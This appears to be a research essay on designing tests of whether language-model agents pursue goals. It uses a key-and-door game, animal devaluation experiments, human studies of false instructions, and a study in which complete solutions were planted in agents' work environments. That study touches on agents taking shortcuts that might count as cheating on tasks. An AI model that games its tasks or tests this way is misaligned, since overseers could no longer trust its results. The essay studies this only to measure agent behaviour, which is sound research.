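Devaluation makes the outcome worth less and leaves the way to it alone, while a rule change does the reverse. Contingency degradation is a closer parallel. The experimenter delivers food just as often when the rat doesn't press, so the food is still worth having but pressing no longer helps. A simple measure of how much an action helps is

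ΔP = P(outcome | action) − P(outcome | no action)

If food arrives in 20 per cent of the seconds in which the rat presses and never otherwise, ΔP is 0.2. If free food also arrives in 20 per cent of the other seconds, ΔP falls to zero.

| Change | With the rat | In the key-and-door game | What an agent with the goal does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome devaluation | The food now disgusts it | The green square is now worthless | Leaves both keys alone |
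| Contingency degradation | Food comes whether or not it presses | The door now opens by itself | Walks through without a key |
| Key swap | Only another lever now brings food | Only the blue key now opens the door | Fetches the blue key |

The key swap goes further than contingency degradation because it also creates a new way to reach the outcome. ΔP falls from 1 to 0 for the yellow key and rises from 0 to 1 for the blue one. In the usual form of degradation, the rat can keep pressing while the free food arrives, so it learns partly from its own actions. In the key-and-door game, however, the agent would have to see the change before it could touch a key.

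Devaluation can reveal whether an agent collects keys in order to reach the green square, which the key swap can't. If an agent switches to the blue key after the swap but still collects keys once the square is worthless, it probably wasn't trying to reach the square.

### Scoring the first choice

The tester can show the agent the swap by letting it watch another player's game or by leaving a log of that game where the agent may read it. Either one has to include the yellow key failing. If the agent only sees the blue key work, it may reasonably assume that both keys work and take whichever is nearer.

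The tester then scores only the first key the agent chooses, because anything the agent does after trying a key may be a response to feedback. Each run therefore gives one useful observation, but the tester can restart a language-model agent from the same record as often as necessary. Some runs should leave out the other player's game, to measure how often the agent takes the blue key without seeing it.

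Suppose agents choose the blue key first in 5 per cent of games without the demonstration and 80 per cent with it. An agent following a fixed yellow-key routine would choose blue first in 5 per cent of games even after the demonstration, so a blue first choice is 16 times as likely from an agent pursuing a goal as from one following that routine. An agent using win-stay, lose-shift on its own results would also start with the yellow key. But an agent that copies whatever it saw last would also choose blue, so the test needs scenes in which copying leads to the wrong key. In the table below, the agent knows that exactly one of the two keys opens the door.

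| What the agent sees | First key if it copies | First key if it plans |
|---|---|---|
| The yellow key fails and the blue key opens the door | Blue | Blue |
| The yellow key fails and the player gives up | Yellow | Blue |
| The blue key opens a cupboard, and nothing suggests the door has changed | Blue | Yellow |

An agent that chooses correctly in all three cases isn't simply copying, but it could still be learning from other players which key opens the door and then always fetching that key. To check for this, the tester can move the objective to the near side of the door, as with announced changes, so that no key is needed. An agent that passes may still only be pursuing the objective in its prompt, so passing doesn't show that it has a standing goal.

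Seeing a change may not have the same effect as being told about it. *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?* (Schulz and Scheuber, 2026) describes an experiment by Olsson and Phelps in which people learned to fear a face by getting a shock, by watching someone else get one, or by being told that a shock would follow. All three groups reacted to the face when they could see it. When it appeared too briefly for them to see consciously, the first two groups still reacted, but the people who had been told did not. The difference may be smaller for a language model, because it reads both announcements and logs as text. A tester can measure it by giving some agents a log and others a sentence with the same facts.

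### Proposals for language models

Schulz and Scheuber also outline a devaluation test, which nobody has run yet, for a language-model agent. Two identical copies of the agent earn rewards for responding to cues, but one trains for much longer than the other. The experimenter then makes one outcome worthless, either by setting its reward to zero in a separate phase or by telling the agent about the change. The agent gets no feedback during the final test.

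Schulz and Scheuber add a control that experiments on rats don't need. Language models have read about habits, so a model might keep responding after long training because textbooks describe this behavior. The control, a "told copy", reads the training history but doesn't undergo the training. If it behaves like the trained agent, the result can't show that training had an effect that reading about it couldn't produce. They accept that this control is imperfect, because reading about training and being trained may have different effects.

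*Do bots feel bad?* (2026) proposes a maze test in which the experimenter adjusts the model's internal activity after each choice instead of giving a reward. The adjustment is positive for gold and negative for mould. The experimenter swaps the two in a later round, and the model should then pursue mould and avoid gold. The model learns the new values from its own choices, so this is closer to reversal learning than to devaluation, even though the adjustments stop during the test phase and leave the model without feedback.

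### Solutions left in plain sight

A large experiment with software tasks rather than games suggests that agents may often fail to use evidence they have seen. In *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore*, Engländer, Althammer and colleagues (2026) put complete, correct solutions into agents' working environments without telling the agents. They recorded how often agents saw the solution and how often they used it. Any command that referred to the solution counted as use, even one that only displayed the file.

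Three models made ten attempts at each task: GPT-OSS-120B, the Chinese model GLM-4.7, and a version of Cohere's Command A Reasoning with extra training on command-line tasks.

| Tasks | Where the solution was | Runs in which the agent saw it | Runs in which the agent used it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench: command-line jobs | A file called solution.sh in the working folder | 79–81% | 37–50% |
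| SWE-Bench Verified: fixing bugs in software | The same | 53–98% | 6–17% |
| AppWorld: everyday tasks such as sending messages | A command in the help text | 91–100% | 0.3–6% |

In AppWorld, the help text stated that the command returned the complete solution to the task. GPT-OSS-120B saw this text in 97.5 per cent of runs but called the command in 0.5 per cent. Its success rate was 2.6 percentage points higher with the planted solution than without it. On Terminal-Bench, where it used the solution much more often, the difference was 11.4 points.

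The Terminal-Bench figures come from runs with a prompt that told agents to investigate every file they found before starting the task. With a basic prompt that lacked this instruction, GPT-OSS-120B used the solution in 23 per cent of runs instead of 37. Use on Terminal-Bench also rose with reasoning effort, from 11 per cent at low effort to 28 at medium and 37 at high. Among the runs in which the model saw the file, use rose from 18 to 46 per cent, so finding the file more often doesn't fully explain the increase. In AppWorld, use stayed near zero at every level of effort.

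GPT-OSS-120B used the solution less often on SWE-Bench when it had a file editor as well as the command line. Its rate of use fell from 17 to 11 per cent in one harness and from 16 to 8 per cent in another. Engländer and colleagues suggest that an agent with an editor starts editing instead of looking around.

They also conclude that the settings that make agents most curious give the best results on the ordinary tasks. That is true of their prompts but not of their tools. The editor made agents less curious about what they didn't expect to find, but it improved their results, raising success on the original tasks from 6 to 51 per cent in the second harness.

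Training on a narrow set of tasks had a similar effect. A model trained on AppWorld tasks solved 44 per cent of them, compared with 35 per cent for a model trained on a wider range of command-line jobs. But it used the planted solution in only 3.7 per cent of runs, compared with 6.3 per cent for the other model. Engländer and colleagues tried three ways of training models to inspect their environment, including removing files partway through a task and putting them back. None of these made the models use the solution more often.

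### Why the agents ignored the solutions

The agents could have lacked the ability to use the solution, suspected a trap, considered it cheating, failed to take it in, or not cared much about finishing the task. Lack of ability is the easiest to rule out. GPT-OSS-120B used the solution far more often on Terminal-Bench when the prompt drew attention to it:

| What GPT-OSS-120B received | Used the file | Completed the task |
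|---|---|---|
| No solution | – | 45% |
| The file, unannounced | 37% | 56% |
| The file, and on seeing it a request to consider whether anything it had observed was relevant | 53% | 60% |
| The text of the solution in the prompt, with no file | – | 76% |
| The file, and an instruction to find and run it | 95% | 82% |

To check whether caution kept agents from using the solutions they saw, Engländer and colleagues had GLM-4.7 read what the agents wrote in the three turns after seeing a solution they did not use. It found no agent that suspected a trap. Agents stated a preference for their own approach in at most 5 per cent of these runs. GLM-4.7 had no separate category for agents that thought using the solution would be cheating, and an agent might have thought so without writing it down. Still, if this were the main reason agents left solutions unused, more of them should have mentioned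 it in their reasoning.

Inattention fits the evidence best. In at least 97 per cent of the SWE-Bench runs where agents saw the solution but didn't use it, their reasoning never mentioned it. The evidence is less clear for GPT-OSS-120B on Terminal-Bench, because in 45 per cent of such runs it mentioned the solution but didn't plan to look at it. Some mentions may mean very little. In one AppWorld run, the model copied "solution" into a list of available apps and moved straight on to the phone app.

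In *Sampling Is Not Curiosity*, Amayuelas, Piękos and colleagues (2026) argue more generally that language-model agents observe without learning, because their weights stay the same whatever they encounter. But GPT-OSS-120B had the same weights when it followed the instruction to run the file, so fixed weights can't be the whole explanation.

If the file called "solution" never entered the agent's reasoning, the agent didn't weigh it against the goal and reject it. Ignoring the file is then better evidence about what the agent notices than about what it wants, and the same is true of an agent that ignores a log about the blue key. Ignoring the file may also suggest weak goal pursuit, since an agent that badly wanted to finish would probably use one command to open it, particularly when its own approach fails more than half the time.

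The key swap also differs from the planted solution, which offered an easier way to finish but left the agent's usual methods working as well as before. An agent that reads a log in which the yellow key fails can see that its plan won't work, so it has a stronger reason to pay attention. Reading about another player's game also looks less like cheating than running a ready-made answer. The models Engländer and colleagues tested are well behind today's best, which might notice more, given how much extra reasoning helped GPT-OSS-120B.

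## When a hidden change makes the prompt false

GPT-OSS-120B often ignored the planted solution but nearly always ran it when the prompt included an instruction to do so. Relying on the prompt like this becomes a problem when the prompt is wrong. Most game prompts explain the rules, so secretly changing a rule may make part of the prompt false. The agent then has to decide whether to trust the prompt or what it observes in the game.

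### Three prompts for the same key swap

A tester could use any of three prompts for the key-and-door game. The first doesn't mention keys, the second includes the line "The yellow key opens the door," and the third adds "The rules of this game never change." In each game, the tester swaps the keys without telling the agent, and the agent keeps trying the yellow one.

If the prompt doesn't mention keys, an agent that keeps trying the yellow key may be acting out of habit, or it may reasonably think that rule changes are rare. If the prompt endorses the yellow key, the agent may also trust the tester, who presumably knows how the door works, and blame its own mistakes when the door stays shut. It may even take the endorsement as a request to use that key.

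If the prompt says the rules never change and the yellow key fails to open the door, a bug is a better explanation than a new rule. An agent that suspects a bug might try the key again in case the bug goes away, or stop and report the problem. Neither response suggests that the agent didn't want to open the door.

The table gives illustrative numbers for this. As in the earlier example, a working yellow key fails 5 per cent of the time by chance. The agent initially assigns a 0.1 per cent probability to the game being broken so that no key works, and each added sentence makes it consider a rule change ten times less likely.

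| Prompt | Initial probability of a swap | After three failures: yellow still works | Keys swapped | Game broken | Failures before fetching blue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doesn't mention keys | 1% | 1% | 90% | 9% | 3 |
| Endorses the yellow key | 0.1% | 6% | 47% | 47% | 4 |
| Also rules out changes | 0.01% | 10% | 8% | 82% | 5 |

The last column assumes that the agent picks the option with the better chance of success per step, where another try takes one step and fetching the blue key takes 20. The agent with the most reassuring prompt should therefore try the yellow key five times before it gives up.

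With that prompt, the probability of a swap never rises above about 9 per cent, no matter how often the yellow key fails. The yellow key fails both when the keys have been swapped and when the game is broken, so the agent can distinguish the two only by trying the blue key.

A language model probably doesn't do these calculations, but a tester can still look for the beliefs they involve. Giving the agent an action for reporting a fault would help distinguish an agent that thinks the game is broken from one acting out of habit, because only the first has a reason to use it. Without that action, both just fail to open the door.

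### People who followed outdated instructions

Psychologists have studied this conflict in people for decades. *The rule-based insensitivity effect* is a systematic review named after the finding that following a rule can make people less responsive to the actual consequences of their actions. The rule can keep influencing what they do after it has stopped being accurate.

In *Instructions, Multiple Schedules, and Extinction*, Hayes, Brownstein and colleagues (1986) studied people who pressed a button for rewards. Some people received accurate instructions, while others received partly inaccurate or minimal ones. The experiment used a multiple schedule, which alternates between different ways of earning the reward, with a separate signal for each. The rewards later stopped, which psychologists call extinction.

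People who hardly adjusted their pressing to the schedule also hardly adjusted when the rewards stopped. Among those who did press differently under each part of the schedule, only people whose pattern the experimenters' instructions couldn't explain adjusted when the rewards stopped. Those whose pattern matched their instructions had apparently been following them, even though their pressing also earned rewards and looked like a response to the rewards.

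An agent's successes before a rule change don't necessarily show a tester that it has learned from experience. If the prompt identifies the yellow key as the correct one and the agent opens the door with it 20 times, the agent may only have followed the prompt and learned nothing from trying the lock.

Extinction differs from the key swap because it leaves no better action to take. Someone who keeps pressing a dead button loses only some effort, while an agent that keeps trying the yellow key also misses its chance to open the door with the blue one.

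### Instructions that were false from the start

In *Instructional control of reinforcement learning* (2009), Doll, Jacobs and colleagues asked people to choose between options that were rewarded with different probabilities. They incorrectly told participants that one option was the most likely to be rewarded, or the least likely. Participants kept following this information even though their own results contradicted it.

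In *Experiential reward learning outweighs instruction prior to adulthood*, Decker, Lourenco and colleagues (2015) reported that the effect was large, at 1.0 to 1.3 standard deviations. They turned the task into a game in which 30 children, 31 adolescents and 26 adults helped a hungry mouse find cheese by choosing between two mouseholes. In two of the three pairs of holes, one hole had cheese 70 per cent of the time and the other 30 per cent. A hint on the screen said that one of the 30 per cent holes had "a good chance of containing cheese".

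A perfect learner would have realised fairly quickly that the hint was false. Suppose it took the hint to mean a 70 per cent chance of cheese and was 99 per cent sure that this was true. Each time it found the hinted hole empty, the odds against the hint would be multiplied by 7/3, and each time it found cheese there, they would be divided by the same amount. After about 14 visits to that hole, on average, the learner would consider the hint as likely to be false as true, and the participants saw the pair 60 times.

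All three age groups followed the hint at first and gradually learned to choose the better hole. When they then chose between new pairings without feedback, the adults still favoured the recommended hole over equally good ones significantly more than the children and adolescents did. The adults did better than the children on the pairs without a hint, so they weren't worse at learning in general.

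Tardiff, Graves and Thompson-Schill (2018), in *The Role of Frontostriatal Systems in Instructed Reinforcement Learning*, repeated the experiment with adults, using Japanese characters as the symbols. They told participants that one symbol had "the best chance of being correct", when its partner had a better chance. They excluded 23 of the 126 participants for failing to learn the other pairs or missing too many trials, so inattention is unlikely to explain the results of the remaining 103.

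By their model's estimates, a typical participant chose the better symbol in the pair with incorrect advice about 43 per cent of the time during training, compared with 66 per cent in an equally difficult pair without advice. In the test without feedback, the typical participant chose the recommended symbol over an equally rewarded one about 83 per cent of the time.

Tardiff and colleagues also applied a weak electric current over the prefrontal cortex of some participants, aiming to strengthen its control over learning. Participants who received a sham treatment began to overcome the false advice between the first and second of the four training blocks, but those who received the current didn't. The difference was small and disappeared later in training, but it fits the finding about adults, because in both cases more mental control went with greater adherence to a false instruction.

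These results are a reason not to treat persistence as a sign of a weak or aimless agent. However, the advice in both experiments was false from the start and the payoffs never changed, so participants had no old rule to give up. Feedback was also noisy, whereas in a deterministic game a single failure would contradict the instruction.

### Biased learning or biased choice

Doll and colleagues considered two explanations for why people kept following false instructions. The instructions might distort what people learn from their results, or people might learn the true values but let the instructions override those values when they choose.

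Standard models of this kind of learning keep an estimate *Q* of how often each option pays off. After every choice, the estimate moves some way towards the result, which is 1 for a reward and 0 for none:

new Q = old Q + α × (result − old Q)

The learning rate α determines how far the estimate moves. In the version of the biased-learning model that Decker and colleagues describe, a person multiplies the adjustment by *b* after a reward from the recommended option and divides it by *b* after a failure. For an option that pays off 30 per cent of the time, the estimate settles on average where the two kinds of adjustment balance:

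0.3 × b × (1 − Q) = 0.7 × Q / b

Without bias, *b* is 1 and *Q* settles at 0.3, the correct value. If *b* is 2, *Q* settles at about 0.63. If *b* is 3, *Q* settles at 0.79, which is higher than the true value of an alternative that pays off 70 per cent of the time. A person with that bias would keep preferring the worse option no matter how much experience they had.

In the biased-choice model that Tardiff and colleagues introduced, the person correctly learns that the option is worth 0.3 but adds a fixed bonus when choosing. A bonus of 0.49 would eventually produce the same preference as a *b* of 3, so we may not be able to tell from the choices alone which process produced them.

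Biased learning explained the data best in the study by Doll and colleagues, but biased choice did in the later study by Tardiff and colleagues. Doll and colleagues' biased-choice model compared the recommended option with chance. Tardiff and colleagues tested a better version, which compared it with the other option on offer. This is some reason to favour biased choice, but one further study with a new model doesn't settle the matter.

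A tester can look for the same distinction in the notes a language-model agent keeps. An agent with biased learning might record a jammed lock every time the yellow key fails. An agent with biased choice might write that the key has failed five times and then try it a sixth time, like the chess models that worked out a move was bad and played it anyway.

Another test is to delete the false line from the prompt partway through the game and leave the record of play unchanged. If the agent immediately fetches the blue key, the line was probably overriding what the agent had already learned. If it continues with the yellow key, the agent may have copied the error into its notes, or the line may not have been the cause.

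### Agents whose tools stop working

Two studies of language-model agents examine failures that contradict what an agent expects. Both involve calls to software tools rather than games, and neither was designed to test false documentation.

In *Hell or High Water* (2025), an agent tries to use a function, finds it unavailable and has to complete its task another way. The error message identifies the function by name as unavailable and includes a request to try a different one. Even so, the agents couldn't reliably use this feedback to find a backup plan. Among open-weight models, those with 70 billion parameters did much better than smaller ones.

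Trust in the prompt does not explain these failures well, because the message left little doubt about what had happened. The paper suggests that biases from training may override clear feedback, since two otherwise similar models behaved very differently. It leaves reasoning models to future work, so its results may not hold for current agents. The larger models did better, which also makes it hard to predict from the human experiments whether more capable agents will keep following false instructions for longer.

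*Feedback That Backfires* (2026) is about small language models that repeat a call they have just seen fail. It focuses on how the harness records failures. Almost every harness adds the exact text of the failed call to the transcript, followed by the error message. This is meant to help the agent avoid the call, and according to the paper, it does for capable models. But a language model tends to continue patterns in its text, and every failed attempt adds another copy of the call for it to imitate.

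An agent could therefore keep trying the yellow key even if it doesn't trust the tester and has never practised with that key. The tester can check for this by replacing the failed calls in the transcript with a short summary such as "The yellow key has failed three times." If the agent then switches sooner, the harness was part of the problem.

An experiment like Singh and colleagues' command-line study could test false documentation directly by adding one condition. The new condition would keep the nohup command silently broken but add a line such as "The nohup command works normally on this system." Any further drop in success would be due to the false line, since the agent, the job and the obstacle would all be the same. Repetition caused by the transcript should affect both versions, so comparing them would largely cancel it out.

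### Silence, a false statement or a caveat

In a test of goals, the simplest choice is to leave the rule out of the prompt and let the agent learn it by playing. The agent then has no statement to distrust when the rule changes. This works for a door and two keys, but some games are too complicated to learn without instructions. A tester can also word the rule so that it stays true, as in "In earlier games, the yellow key opened the door." The agent gets the same initial help without being told that the key will keep working.

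Another option is a caveat such as "These rules may be out of date", which identifies the part of the prompt to doubt, unlike a general warning. It still raises the agent's estimate of the hazard rate, as any warning does, so the tester should also include it in some games without a change.

Comparing all three prompts is more informative than using only one. Suppose an agent opens the changed door in 80 per cent of games when the prompt doesn't mention keys, 50 per cent when it states that the yellow key works, and 75 per cent when it adds the caveat. The false statement lowers the success rate by 30 points, and the caveat restores 25 of them. Most of the extra failures then come from relying on the false statement, because the same agent usually finds the blue key when the prompt includes the caveat.

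One could object that a test without false statements is unrealistic. Software manuals describe old versions, colleagues pass on outdated advice, and an agent will sometimes have to finish a job with instructions that no longer apply. Someone deciding whether to rely on an agent needs to know how it behaves in that situation, and a test can't show this if its prompts always either state the rules correctly or leave them out.

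The objection is right about reliability, but a test with a false prompt measures trust as well as goals. An agent could fail because it doesn't care about the door or because it trusts the tester too much, and these failures would need different remedies. Some trust is also desirable, because an agent that discarded its instructions after every unexpected result would be hard to direct.

Success is stronger evidence than failure, though. A system that only does what its prompt suggests will stay with the yellow key, so good reading alone can't explain an agent that reaches the door with the blue key. If an agent pursuing the goal succeeds in 60 per cent of these games and a prompt-follower in 5 per cent, success favours goal pursuit by 12 to 1, while failure favours prompt-following by only 2.4 to 1. Success still doesn't rule out win-stay, lose-shift, which would also lead the agent to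 the blue key.

The tester can separate trust from the other causes of failure by changing where the false statement appears. The sentence about the yellow key could be in the system prompt in some games and on an old sign beside the door in others. If the agent gives up on the yellow key after one failure when the sentence is on the sign, but only after five when it is in the prompt, the difference reflects how much the agent trusts each source.
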